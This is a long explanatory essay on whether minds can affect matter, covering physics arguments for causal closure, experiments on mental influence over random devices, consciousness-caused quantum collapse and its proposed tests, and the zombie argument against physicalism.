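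The Core Theory might fail in brains if the known particles behaved differently there. The kind of theory Carroll describes comes with a limit, which depends on how much energy particles exchange when they interact, whereas Newton's theory of gravity gave no hint of where it would stop working. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6. For the theory to fail in a neuron on these grounds, physicists would have to be wrong about its limit by a factor of a billion.

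The theory might also leave out a particle that matters in brains. Carroll's answer relies on a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can deflect an electron, colliding an electron with its antiparticle can create the unknown particle. Physicists have therefore searched for such particles by colliding known ones. At CERN, they measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, because any additional light particle would give it another way to decay and shorten its life. The result corresponds to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 types of neutrino, and the theory already contains three. This rules out unknown particles with less than half the Z boson's mass that interact with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the vast number that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits an atom in the body.

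Much heavier particles could have escaped detection, but they would have to be rare, because astronomers would have noticed their gravity if they outweighed all the dark matter. There could be at most about one particle of 3 × 10¹¹ electron volts per litre, or roughly one per brain.

That leaves a weak force that adds up over many particles, as gravity does. Experiments show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. Over a micrometre, which is smaller than most cells, a force a billion times stronger than gravity could have gone unnoticed, but it would still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism. At the scale of single atoms, a new force could be at most about a millionth as strong as electromagnetism. For two charges an atom's width apart, the resulting energy would be over a thousand times smaller than the energy of molecules'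 random motion at body temperature.

Pitts largely agrees with Carroll about this. If minds worked through an undiscovered field, experimenters ought to have found it. But Pitts's kind of interactionist thinks that the mind acts directly on the known fields, not that it is a field itself. Carroll acknowledges that his argument assumes the world is entirely physical, so it cannot by itself refute someone who denies that.

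Carroll answers this opponent in a companion paper, *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He considers a mind that changes the masses or charges of particles, as Lowe suggested, or laws that apply only to matter as complex as a brain. He concedes that existing data do not strictly rule out such laws, because collider experiments involve only a few particles at a time. But they would contradict the principle that a particle responds only to the fields at its own location. Under that principle, an electron responds to the same fields in the same way whether it is in a brain or a rock. A brain is also not an extreme environment by the standards of particle physics. If it is divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics, there is fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

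Carroll also rejects the idea that particles carry an additional mental property. If electrons could be either happy or sad, calculations of how they scatter would have to count twice as many kinds of electron, and the results would disagree badly with experiment. If every electron were happy, the calculations would be unaffected, but the happiness would have no effect on how electrons behave.

The physicist Don Page, in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), objects that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is right that nobody has tested the theory inside a working brain with anything like the precision of a collider. The same is true of teapots, but people worry only about brains because they have other reasons to think brains are special. The physical evidence makes empirical dualism unlikely,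 but someone who finds those other reasons overwhelming can consistently reject causal closure.

### Has neuroscience found a gap?

Cucu (2023), in *Turning the Tables*, claims that what neuroscientists know about voluntary action points to a non-physical cause. He considers actions that people start without an outside cue, such as lifting a finger whenever they feel like it. Before such a movement, activity passes from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, through the frontal cortex to the motor cortex, and then to the muscles. Normally a neuron fires faster because other neurons stimulate it. Cucu argues that this chain of stimulation must begin somewhere, and asks what could make the first neurons fire faster.

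He rejects each physical candidate. Experimenters exclude outside cues, and cued movements take a different route through the brain. Hormones act too slowly. Pacemaker cells, which fire rhythmically without input, seem to him to exist only in the heart, and to be too regular to explain irregular choices anyway. The remaining possibility is that proteins in the neuron change shape and open a channel, which takes energy. But the only molecules known to force channels open in the right way are drugs and toxins from outside the body, and he thinks unusually fast molecules and quantum events would open the channels too rarely. He concludes that no physical system supplies the energy, that energy is therefore not conserved, and that the mind is the most likely cause.

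According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim clearly needs further investigation. Several steps already look weak. Cucu is mistaken about pacemaker cells, since many neurons fire without input, including many in the basal ganglia, where his series begins. His argument about rare events also does not account for the number of connections a neuron has. He cites a rate of one spontaneous release of chemical messenger every 100 to 1,000 seconds at each release site, measured where nerves meet muscles in frogs. He also notes that a neuron can connect to as many as 10,000 others. If each connection leaked at that rate, a neuron would receive between 10 and 100 spontaneous signals every second.

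He also says that if chance events explain a neuron's normal rate of firing, they cannot explain an increase. But random activity drifts up and down. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that people make these uncued movements when their background neural activity happens to drift across a threshold. Looking back from each movement would then reveal a rise beforehand, even if accumulated noise were its only cause. Cucu replies that the drift might itself be an effect of the mind. That is possible, but the recordings would then fit both accounts and give no support to his.

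His complaint about Montero and Papineau is fair, because nobody has traced a voluntary action through a complete chain of physical causes. But he is too quick to infer that no mechanism exists because none is known. Nobody can list all the causes of a particular gust of wind, and few people conclude that it had a non-physical cause.

### Could a mind shift the odds?

Quantum mechanics seems to leave minds more room to move matter. If physical laws give only probabilities, a mind might influence which outcome occurs without pushing anything. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that an intention raises the probability that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, will release its chemical messenger. On their account this takes no energy.

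One such intervention would prove no more than a single mismatched pair of duplicates, but a mind that regularly got its way would change the odds. A release to which physics gives a 20 per cent chance might happen 30 per cent of the time when the woman intends to speak. As Carroll notes, a proposal like this is a drastic change to quantum mechanics, whose rule for calculating probabilities leaves no place for anyone's wishes. (Theories on which consciousness triggers quantum measurements are a different idea and need not change the odds.)

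The best-known attempt to detect such an effect ran from 1979 until 2007 at Robert Jahn's laboratory at Princeton University, where volunteers tried to influence electronic random event generators by thought alone. In the standard design, the device produced 200 random binary digits at a time and counted how many matched a preset pattern, so the average should have been 100. Before each run, volunteers said whether they would try to raise the count, lower it or leave it alone. In 1997 Jahn and his colleagues reported that, over twelve years of work with about a hundred volunteers, the counts had moved in the intended direction by about one digit in every ten thousand. Over so many runs, this small shift amounted to more than seven standard deviations from chance.

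Jahn's group then repeated the experiment with laboratories in Freiburg and Giessen, using the same kind of equipment, and they published the results in 2000. The difference between high and low runs was in the intended direction at all three sites, but it was about a tenth of the size they expected and not statistically significant. In 2006 Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 experiments of this type, by many researchers, and found a very small but statistically significant overall effect. But larger experiments tended to have smaller effects, and the team's simulations showed that this pattern could arise if researchers had left unsuccessful small studies unpublished.

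The experiments therefore give little reason to think that minds influence random machines. This is only limited evidence against interactionism, because few interactionists think a mind can directly move anything outside its own body. An effect on the machines would have been strong evidence against the causal closure of physics, but its absence leaves open whether minds change the probabilities of events in neurons.

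### A mind that leaves no trace

A dualist who finds the evidence for closure convincing can still say that minds cause movements. One option, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to accept that some movements have both a sufficient physical cause and a mental one. Critics object that the mental cause would have nothing left to contribute. Eugene Mills replies that a sufficient cause need not explain everything about its effect. A rock can be enough to break a window without explaining why this is the third window broken in the house this year. That is true, but the breakage is the third only because of what happened to other windows, whereas a pain that made the woman hop would presumably have to affect the hop itself.

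Lowe's later proposal, from 2008, is more ingenious. He suggests that some brain states cause simultaneous mental states, which in turn cause the brain states' usual physical effects. A scientist watching the woman's brain would see one physical event follow another exactly as the laws predict, with no delay to reveal the mental event between them. Lowe's view is therefore interactionist, but it is not empirical dualism, since matter still behaves as physics predicts.

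It even seems compatible with closure in its usual form, because the brain state is sufficient for the movement, though only through the mind. In *The causal closure principle*, Sophie Gibb (2015) argues more broadly that recent work on causation reveals a serious flaw in how philosophers have formulated closure. If she is right, physicalists may need a better statement of what the evidence supports.

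The main objection to Lowe's proposal is that it needs an absurd coincidence, in which every mental state happens to have exactly the effect that its physical cause would be expected to have without it. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to speak of coincidences among basic causal laws. The philosopher Ralph Weir objects instead that the proposal adds a causal step without explaining anything more. If simplicity is a guide, epiphenomenalism does better, because it makes the same predictions with fewer causes. Carroll similarly argues that if a physical state inevitably leads to a mental state, which inevitably leads to behaviour, we can leave out the mental state when predicting behaviour.

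The proposal has odd consequences for the two women. Suppose the duplicate's brain matches the woman's at noon but produces no pain. If pain is a necessary link between the brain state and the answer "Yes", the duplicate should fail to say "Yes", and the two regions will stop matching. If the duplicate's brain can produce the "Yes" without pain, it is hard to see why the woman's brain needed the pain either.

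### Is an interacting mind just more physics?

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) argues that interactionism isn't really a form of dualism, because minds that influence physical events are simply another part of physics. Quarks and gluons are different types of thing, and nobody calls it dualism to believe in both. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar point in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014). If a soul pushed particles around, physicists could study the laws it obeyed, as they have done with new forces.

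Interactionists can answer that affecting matter does not make something physical. Cucu uses what he calls the standard definition, on which nothing fundamentally mental counts as physical, as in the puzzle about the two regions. Electric charge was a new basic property when physicists added it, but it was not mental. If physicists found that their basic equations needed a term for how much something hurts, they could call the result physics, but physicalists would have lost the argument in every sense they cared about.

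Still, Tomasik is right that if minds push on matter according to simple mathematical laws, it may matter little whether we call them physical. But many interactionists expect no such laws, because they believe that people act for reasons. Cucu and Pitts point out that a mind described by the equations of field theory would have causes with little apparent connection to reasons, beliefs or desires. If these interactionists are right, physicists could measure a mind's effects but never include the mind in their theory, though this also makes the view harder to test.

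Even if physicists discovered a complete law of mental force, describing exactly how pain moves the molecules in a neuron, that would not settle the whole dispute. It would still make sense to ask whether something could move the molecules in exactly the same way without being painful.

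## Could consciousness play a part in quantum measurement?

In the most fully developed theory on which minds affect matter, consciousness is why quantum events have definite outcomes at all. The theory involves no new force, and consciousness does not change the odds of any quantum event.

Physicists describe an electron by a wave function, which need not give it a definite position. The electron may be in a superposition of two places, each with a number called an amplitude. While nobody measures the electron, its wave function changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. But whenever physicists measure the electron's position, they find it in one place, and afterwards the wave function describes an electron only there. Physicists call this sudden change collapse. According to the Born rule, the chance of finding the electron in a given place is the square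 of that place's amplitude.

If an electron can pass through either of two slits, the two possibilities can cancel out, so that it never lands on some parts of the screen that it could reach if only one slit were open. This effect, called interference, shows that the electron's superposition is more than ignorance about where it is, and that the superposition has not collapsed.

It is unclear what counts as a measurement. A measuring device is made of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to it too. When the device interacts with a superposed electron, it should enter a superposition of reading "left" and reading "right", and a physicist who looks at it should enter a superposition of seeing each reading. Some physicists accept this and conclude that both outcomes happen, in different branches of reality. Others think collapse happens spontaneously, and still others think particles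 always have definite positions. A fourth option is that collapse happens when this chain of interactions reaches a conscious mind.

### Wigner's friend

John von Neumann, who gave the standard account of collapse in 1932, was cautious about what consciousness does, though many writers credit this idea to him. *Between Myth and History* (2025) documents his caution and traces how the stronger reading took hold. Eugene Wigner made the proposal plainly in 1961. He imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who watches for a flash of light. Schrödinger's equation implies that, until Wigner asks him, the friend is in a superposition of having seen the flash and not having seen it. Wigner thought this absurd because it implied that his friend had been in "suspended animation", and he concluded that conscious beings do not obey the same equation as atoms.

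Few physicists agreed. A review, *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), calls the idea discredited and reports that Wigner gave it up after learning of Dieter Zeh's work on decoherence. In decoherence, a superposition spreads into the surrounding air, light and heat until nobody can detect the interference. This explains why nobody notices tables in superposition, but it does not select one outcome, so it leaves Wigner's question unanswered.

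In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Kelvin McQueen point out that the two usual objections rely on each other. Many physicists reject Wigner's idea because it leads to dualism, while many philosophers reject interactionism because they think physics is causally closed. But collapse appears to be a gap in physics that a mind could fill, so neither objection works against someone who accepts both Wigner's idea and interactionism. Chalmers and McQueen do not endorse the idea, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds view, but they wanted to see whether anyone could turn it into a precise theory.

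### A mind that could never wake up

The proposal begins with the idea that consciousness resists superposition. Suppose a woman reads a device that has measured a superposed electron. The superposition passes from the electron to the device, then to her eye and the early visual areas of her brain. When it reaches the brain states that go with experience, the whole chain collapses to a single outcome, with the usual probabilities.

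The simplest version of the theory forbids all superpositions of experience, and the quantum Zeno effect refutes it. Under Schrödinger's equation, a system never jumps from one definite state to another, so a brain going from dreamless sleep to waking has to pass through superpositions of the two, in which waking at first has a tiny amplitude.

In a toy model, the brain's state is an arrow that turns steadily through 90 degrees in one second, from "asleep" to "awake". If nothing interferes, the brain is certain to be awake at the end. Suppose instead that its state collapses ten times, at equal intervals. By the first collapse the arrow has turned 9 degrees, and the chance of falling back to "asleep" is the square of the cosine of 9 degrees, about 97.6 per cent. The chance of falling back all ten times is 78 per cent. This rises to 97.6 per cent with a hundred collapses and 99.8 per cent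 with a thousand. If superpositions of experience can never occur, the brain is in effect collapsing all the time, and the chance is 100 per cent. Then nobody could ever wake up, and consciousness could never have appeared in the universe.

In *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen* (2022), Chalmers and McQueen extend the argument to theories on which any kind of measurement causes collapse. One way to avoid the problem is to accept a strong form of dualism on which definite experiences need not go with definite brain states, but they look for a less drastic solution.

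### Collapse as a gambling game

Their solution allows superpositions of experience but makes them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a game between gamblers. If one gambler starts with $60 and the other with $40, and they bet a dollar on each toss of a fair coin until one has all the money, the first wins 60 per cent of the time. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate in the same way until one reaches 100 per cent, which reproduces the Born rule.

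Chalmers and McQueen add that the more the superposed experiences differ, the faster the superposition collapses. A superposition of agony and a tickle would collapse almost at once, but a superposition of two very similar pains could last longer. Collapse has to be slow enough for people to wake up and fast enough for them to see definite results.

The theory therefore needs a measure of how much two experiences differ. Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. IIT assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures how much the whole system constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. A system with a higher Φ is supposed to be more conscious. IIT also assigns each state a structure, the Q-shape, which is supposed to fix what the experience is like. IIT is highly controversial, but Chalmers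 and McQueen use it as an example of a precise theory, and another could take its place.

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, proposed linking collapse to Φ alone, which might seem simpler. Chalmers and McQueen object that someone looking at a screen in a superposition of blue and green might be equally conscious either way. The two states would then have the same Φ, so the superposition would not collapse and she would never see a definite colour. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, replies that blue and green excite different brain cells and evoke different memories, so their values of Φ will almost certainly differ slightly. Nobody can say whether that difference is enough to cause collapse without actual numbers for the brain and for the speed of collapse. Kent's reply seems right about human beings, but the objection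 still applies to artificial devices whose states have exactly equal Φ.

The repaired theory also has a problem, which Chalmers and McQueen acknowledge. Wigner linked collapse to consciousness because he thought a superposed experience was absurd, but the repaired theory requires such experiences, if only brief or slight ones. Someone in a superposition would report one experience or the other, unlike someone with double vision, who reports seeing two objects. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that there may be something it is like to be in such a state, though nobody can notice or report it. Kent suggests that experience might vanish until the collapse. Either answer is coherent, but if superposed experiences are possible, it is less clear why they should collapse.

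### One device, two predictions

The theory that consciousness causes collapse is testable because a quantum computer can put a system into a superposition and check for interference. Some results already rule out extreme versions. Experimenters have found interference in molecules of around 2,000 atoms, which they would not have found if every particle were conscious and consciousness caused rapid collapse.

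One of the simplest systems to which IIT assigns any consciousness is a pair of binary elements that swap values at every step. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller 2023, revised March 2026) proposes building this system from two photons in a loop of crossed optical cables, with polarisation representing 0 or 1.

An experimenter could put photon A into an equal superposition of 0 and 1 while B is 0, so that the pair is in a superposition of 00 and 10. After a while, she repeats the same operation on A. Because the operation is its own reverse, measuring A then always gives 0 if the superposition has survived. If it has collapsed, measuring A gives 0 only half the time.

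The collapse theory's prediction depends on the version of IIT. On Chalmers and McQueen's reading of IIT 3.0, the pair's experience depends partly on which states could come next if one element kept its value and the other were random. If A is 1, the next state is 01 or 11, and if A is 0, it is 00 or 10. This means the two halves of the superposition involve different experiences, so the superposition should collapse. In IIT 4.0, all four states of the pair have the same causal structure and therefore the same experience, so the theory predicts no collapse.

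For 1,000 runs on a perfectly isolated device, the second theory predicts 1,000 zeros, as ordinary quantum mechanics does. The first predicts that the proportion of zeros is ½(1 + *e*^(−*Γt*)), where *t* is the waiting time and *Γ* is the rate of collapse. That gives about 684 zeros if *Γt* is 1, and about 500 after a long wait.

Nobody knows the value of *Γ*, so if the experimenter found 1,000 zeros, a defender of IIT 3.0 could say that a system with so little consciousness collapses too slowly to detect. Whether the device counts as conscious also depends on how one describes it. If the basic units are the photons rather than the places they pass through, each photon keeps its own polarisation, the two never interact, and Φ is zero.

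A result of 684 zeros would be hard to interpret too, because stray interactions with the surroundings also destroy superpositions. The experimenter would need to show that the rate of collapse follows differences in experience. Under IIT 3.0, 01 and 10 differ twice as much as 00 and 10, so a superposition of 01 and 10 should collapse faster. But ordinary noise that disturbs each photon independently also destroys that superposition twice as fast as one of 00 and 10.

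McQueen and colleagues found a deeper problem. The simplest collapse law gives each state of the device a number and makes the speed of collapse depend on the gap between two states' numbers. The four states of the pair are related like the corners of a square, with 00 opposite 11. A suitable law would have to place them on a line so that neighbouring corners are equally far apart and opposite corners are further apart. If 00 is at zero, its neighbours 01 and 10 must be at equal distances on either side of it. But 11 must be equally far from 01 and 10, so it must also be at zero, when it should be further from 00 than they are. A theory can avoid this by using many collapse terms, one for each component of the Q-shape. For *n* elements with *d* possible values each, that makes (2ⁿ − 1)(2*d*ⁿ + 1) terms, which is 27 for the pair and 385 for three elements with three values. This undermines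 the hope that the theory would be simple to test, but does not refute it.

### More elaborate observers

Other experimenters have used devices that act more like observers. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran small programs in the role of Wigner's friend on an IBM quantum computer. The most elaborate recorded one measurement and used it to decide whether to stake a quarter or three quarters on the next. On some runs the experimenters read the program's record, and on others they reversed everything it had done and measured the original particle. They combined the results into a score that could not have exceeded 0 if the program's measurement had collapsed the wave function. Ordinary quantum mechanics allows a score of up to about 0.83. The simplest program scored 0.465 and the betting program 0.306. The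 betting program's lower score is expected, because its circuit is longer and noisier.

These programs therefore showed no sign of the collapse that Wigner expected of his friend. This is weak evidence about consciousness, because few people would think a program with two memory bits is conscious. Laux and Cavalcanti leave open that new physics might appear with more sophisticated observers. They say a decisive test, which would run human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer, may be far in the future.

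### Stapp and the watched brain

The physicist Henry Stapp gives the mind a more active part. In *Searle's "Dualism Revisited"* (2008), he argues that brain activity depends on calcium ions small enough for quantum uncertainty to matter, so a brain's state spreads over many possible patterns of activity. In his account of collapse, the person's mind chooses a question, and nature's answer follows the usual quantum probabilities. No known physical law determines which question the mind chooses.

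In an earlier paper, *Von Neumann's Formulation of Quantum Theory and the Role of Mind*, Stapp argues that this is enough to control the body. If a woman wants to raise her arm, her mind can ask again and again whether her brain is in the arm-raising pattern. Once the answer is yes, repeating the question rapidly holds the pattern in place. Stapp thus uses the Zeno effect, which would keep Chalmers and McQueen's sleeper asleep, to explain how mind moves matter. This is the strong form of empirical dualism, since a physicist who knew everything about the woman's brain could not calculate the odds that her arm would go up.

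Stapp thinks that decoherence does not weaken the quantum Zeno effect. But *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014) tested this in a model brain, and the effect broke down. *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (2014) adds that Stapp's argument is circular. The Zeno effect might explain how repeated questions keep a brain in the same state, but it does not explain how a mind puts a question to a brain, which is the interaction that needed explaining.

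### What a positive result would show

Suppose a future quantum computer runs a detailed simulation of a human brain, and the computer's superpositions collapse faster than any noise can explain, at rates that correlate with the differences between the experiences such a brain would have. Gravity, which some physicists think causes collapse, would be an unlikely explanation. *How Gravity Can Explain the Collapse of the Wavefunction* (2025) estimates that a quantum computer would need about 10¹⁷ fully entangled quantum bits for gravity to collapse its state in about a second.

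Such a result would be momentous. It would show that Schrödinger's equation fails in systems organised like brains, and it would refute the standard many-worlds view. It would also overturn Carroll's argument that an electron behaves the same way in a brain as in a rock. (If the superpositions did not collapse, a defender of the theory could still say that only living tissue is conscious.)

Yet a physicalist could accept all of this. If pain is a brain state, a law that pain resists superposition is a law about brain states. It would be an odd law, because the basic laws found so far do not involve anything so complicated, but nothing in it would be non-physical. A dualist would say that the pain resists superposition and that a psychophysical law makes the brain state collapse with it. Chalmers and McQueen concede that if pain and the brain state always occur together, no experiment can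 distinguish these accounts. They also accept that there is a possible world of "quantum zombies", where brain states cause collapse and nobody feels anything. A quantum zombie with a stubbed toe would be as likely as the woman to say "Yes, it hurts".

Defenders of the dualist account give two reasons for preferring it if we already have reason to believe that consciousness is a fundamental property. It makes a fundamental law concern a fundamental property, and it lets experience affect behaviour. But physicalists who identify pain with a brain state already think that pain affects behaviour, so the second reason gives them no motive to prefer dualism. The first depends on consciousness being fundamental, which they deny.

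## How does the zombie argument work?

The zombie argument is meant to show that consciousness is fundamental. If a world physically identical to ours could have contained only zombies, which have no experience, then experience must be something more than the physical facts.

### From automata to imitation men

René Descartes did not think a mindless body could pass for a person, so he never had to consider zombies. He argued that we could tell a machine made to look human from a real person, since it could not use language creatively or respond sensibly to whatever happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, he implied that people deprived of their minds might still breathe, and even walk or sing mindlessly, but would no longer behave like people.

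In the nineteenth century, scientists began to think that physics could explain all human movement, including speech. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata", whose feelings have no effect on what they do. In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout pointed out that, if Huxley was right, human bodies would have built the same bridges, made the same speeches in Parliament and had the same arguments about materialism even if nobody had ever felt anything. Stout was describing what we would now call a zombie world, but he meant it as an objection to Huxley's view, because he thought common sense would find this implication incredible.

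In 1970 the philosopher Keith Campbell used a similar idea against physicalists. He described an "imitation man" whose brain states match ours in every physical and chemical property, but who feels no pain and sees no colours. If such a man is possible, pain cannot simply be a brain state, because he has the brain state without the pain. Campbell still thought that physiology could in principle explain every event in the brain, according to Bricke's *Interaction and Physiology* (1975), and he did not conclude that minds affect matter. *Imitation-Man and the 'New' Epiphenomenalism* (1978) reports that he called his view a "new" epiphenomenalism.

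In two papers from 1974, Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in general. He argued that physicalists must accept an "Entailment Thesis", that the physical truths entail the mental ones. If zombies are possible, this thesis is false. But Kirk's arguments that zombies are possible relied on much the same intuitions as the idea of zombies itself, so they could not persuade anyone who did not already share those intuitions. Kirk later changed his mind and argued that zombies are not even conceivable.

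### Why pain is not like heat

In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that sensations are brain processes, much as water is H₂O. Identity theorists usually thought that this was true but could have been false. They could therefore accept that pain might have occurred without C-fibres firing, while insisting that it never actually does.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argues that this position is inconsistent. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but someone else might have, and then "the inventor of bifocals" would have described that person. "Franklin", however, refers to the same man in every possible situation we describe. Kripke calls such terms rigid designators. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they cannot refer to different things in any possible situation. Kripke thinks "heat" and "molecular motion" are both rigid, so if heat is molecular motion,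 it could not have been anything else. He thinks "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are rigid too, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, no possible creature could have one without the other.

It certainly seems that a creature could, so identity theorists have to explain why this impression is mistaken. A similar impression about heat is easy to explain. People who say that heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion are really imagining that something else might have caused the sensation they get from a fire. That is possible, but then something other than heat would feel hot.

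This explanation depends on the difference between heat and the feeling of heat, but there is no such difference for pain. Anything that feels like pain is pain, and if a woman's C-fibres fired without her feeling pain, she would not be in pain.

Kripke also puts the point in terms of creation. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, even if nobody exists to feel them. To make C-fibres fire, God only has to create creatures with C-fibres. But then it seems he could have let these creatures feel the firing as pain, as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing. If he had that choice, pain is not the same thing as the firing of C-fibres.

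Kripke did not claim to have refuted physicalism. He admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres, and that physicalists might find some other explanation of the impression. His argument also has a weakness when it concerns one particular pain. As Chalmers points out, a physicalist could say that the pain in the woman's toe at noon could not have existed unless those very nerves had fired, and that a similar feeling without that firing would have been a different pain. It is hard to know which individual pains would exist in other possible worlds. Chalmers avoids the problem by asking whether all the physical facts together guarantee the facts about experience.

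### P and Q

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for all the microphysical truths about the universe, covering every fundamental physical thing in it. Q can be any truth about experience, such as "the woman who stubbed her toe is in pain". In its simplest form, his argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
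3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise is the least controversial. If the physical facts could have been the same without the woman's pain, then those facts alone don't determine that she is in pain. Q has to be a positive truth, such as that someone is in pain, because physicalists can allow that a physical duplicate of our world might also contain ghosts.

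In the first premise, a statement is "conceivable" if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. It is conceivable that pigs fly, but not that 2 + 2 = 5. People can be wrong about what is conceivable. Someone might think they can conceive of Fermat's last theorem being false because they can picture leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample. But the theorem is true, so they are picturing mathematicians who have made a mistake. Chalmers therefore means ideal conceivability, which requires that even a perfect reasoner could not find a contradiction.

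We aren't perfect reasoners, so we need some reason to think that zombies would pass this test. Chalmers compares them to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the idea makes sense, and he argues that anyone who disagrees should point out the contradiction. The comparison gives little support on its own, because consciousness is much harder to understand than unicycles, so a contradiction could be much harder to spot.

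Chalmers also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of a large country each do the job of one nerve cell, signal to each other by radio, and together control a robot body. Many people doubt that this system would feel anything. Chalmers suspects that it would, but his argument only requires that the doubt makes sense. Replacing the people with nerve cells that do the same jobs would produce an ordinary human brain. Chalmers thinks that if the pattern of signals did not logically guarantee experience in the first system, using cells instead of people cannot add that guarantee, so it still makes sense to wonder whether the brain feels anything.

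Another argument comes from Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined a scientist named Mary. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. It seems she could not work out what it is like to see red. If the truths about experience could be deduced from physical truths by reasoning alone, she would be able to do so.

Chalmers's most substantial argument explains why Mary would fail. Physics describes how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes, and from this we can only deduce more facts about arrangement and change. That is enough to deduce that a hurricane spins or that the woman's mouth forms the word "Yes". To deduce that she is in pain, we would need to define pain by what it does. If "pain" meant whatever state makes people wince and complain after an injury, a zombie would be a contradiction, because it would have that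 state. Chalmers and most philosophers think the word doesn't mean this. Those who disagree should reject the first premise.

### Is water H₂O in every possible world?

The second premise seems to have obvious counterexamples. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O; chemists had to investigate. But if Kripke is right, water is H₂O in every possible world, so "water is not H₂O" is conceivable but impossible. A physicalist could say the same about zombies.

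Chalmers replies that we can evaluate a sentence at a possible world in two ways. Take a world like Putnam's Twin Earth, in which the liquid in the rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Suppose this turns out to be our own world. If chemists discovered tomorrow that everyone has been drinking XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is not H₂O.

If the chemists were right that water is H₂O, and the XYZ world is only a way things might have been, then our word "water" still refers to H₂O when we describe that world. So we should say that its rivers contain something that looks and tastes like water but isn't.

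| Liquid in the rivers | Is "Water is not H₂O" true if this world turns out to be ours? | Is it true if this world is only an alternative to ours? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | No, because "water" refers to H₂O | No, because "water" refers to H₂O |
| XYZ | Yes, because "water" refers to XYZ | No, because "water" still refers to H₂O |

Chalmers calls the pattern of answers in the middle column the sentence's primary intension and the pattern in the right-hand column its secondary intension, so he calls his analysis two-dimensional. When people conceive that water is not H₂O, there is a possible world that matches what they have in mind. Kripke showed only that "a world where water is not H₂O" is the wrong description of it. Chalmers argues that the other standard examples, such as heat, work the same way. He therefore revises the second premise to say that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily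 possible, meaning that it is true at some world in the sense of the middle column. Physicalists who accept that zombies are conceivable usually reply that consciousness is a special case.

For physicalism to be false, P without Q has to be possible in the sense of the right-hand column. The difference between the columns does not matter for Q because, as Kripke said, nothing could feel like pain without being pain, whereas the XYZ world has something that seems like water and isn't.

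Chalmers adds that the argument would still hold even if "pain" did work like "water". Suppose a possible world were physically identical to ours, but its rivers contained nothing that even looked or tasted like water. Then the watery appearance of our rivers would be something over and above the physical facts. Likewise, if a physical duplicate of the woman could lack the feel of pain, that feel would be something over and above the physical facts, whatever we call it.

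### The hidden nature of mass

The difference between the columns might matter for P. Things with mass resist acceleration and attract each other. Suppose that "mass" works like "water" and refers to whichever property does these things in our world. In another world, a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do the same things, and every equation and measurement would be the same. If that world turned out to be ours, "mass" would refer to schmass and P would be true. But if our world contains mass, the other world is not physically identical to it, because it contains schmass instead.

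Perhaps people who think they are imagining zombies are really imagining creatures made of schmass. A creature with the same structure and real mass might have to be conscious. For this to be right, the hidden nature of properties like mass must make the difference between pain and no pain, since nothing else differs between the two worlds. This is the view that goes back to Bertrand Russell, on which the inner nature of matter is experience or something that makes up experience. Chalmers calls it Russellian monism. The final version of the argument is therefore:

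1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is metaphysically possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers expects many physicalists to reject Russellian monism because it requires the basic properties of matter to have a special nature that no physicist has ever detected. In 1996 he doubted that "mass" works like "water", since he thought that anything that did what mass does would be mass. Either way, he thought, a world could match ours in everything physics describes without matching it in consciousness. Russellian monists also face the combination problem. Nobody knows how the inner natures of countless particles could add up to a single pain.

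### Upside-down colours

Physicalists hold that the physical facts guarantee every truth about experience. The argument does not need zombies to challenge this, because physicalists would be wrong if even one experience could have been different while the physical facts stayed the same.

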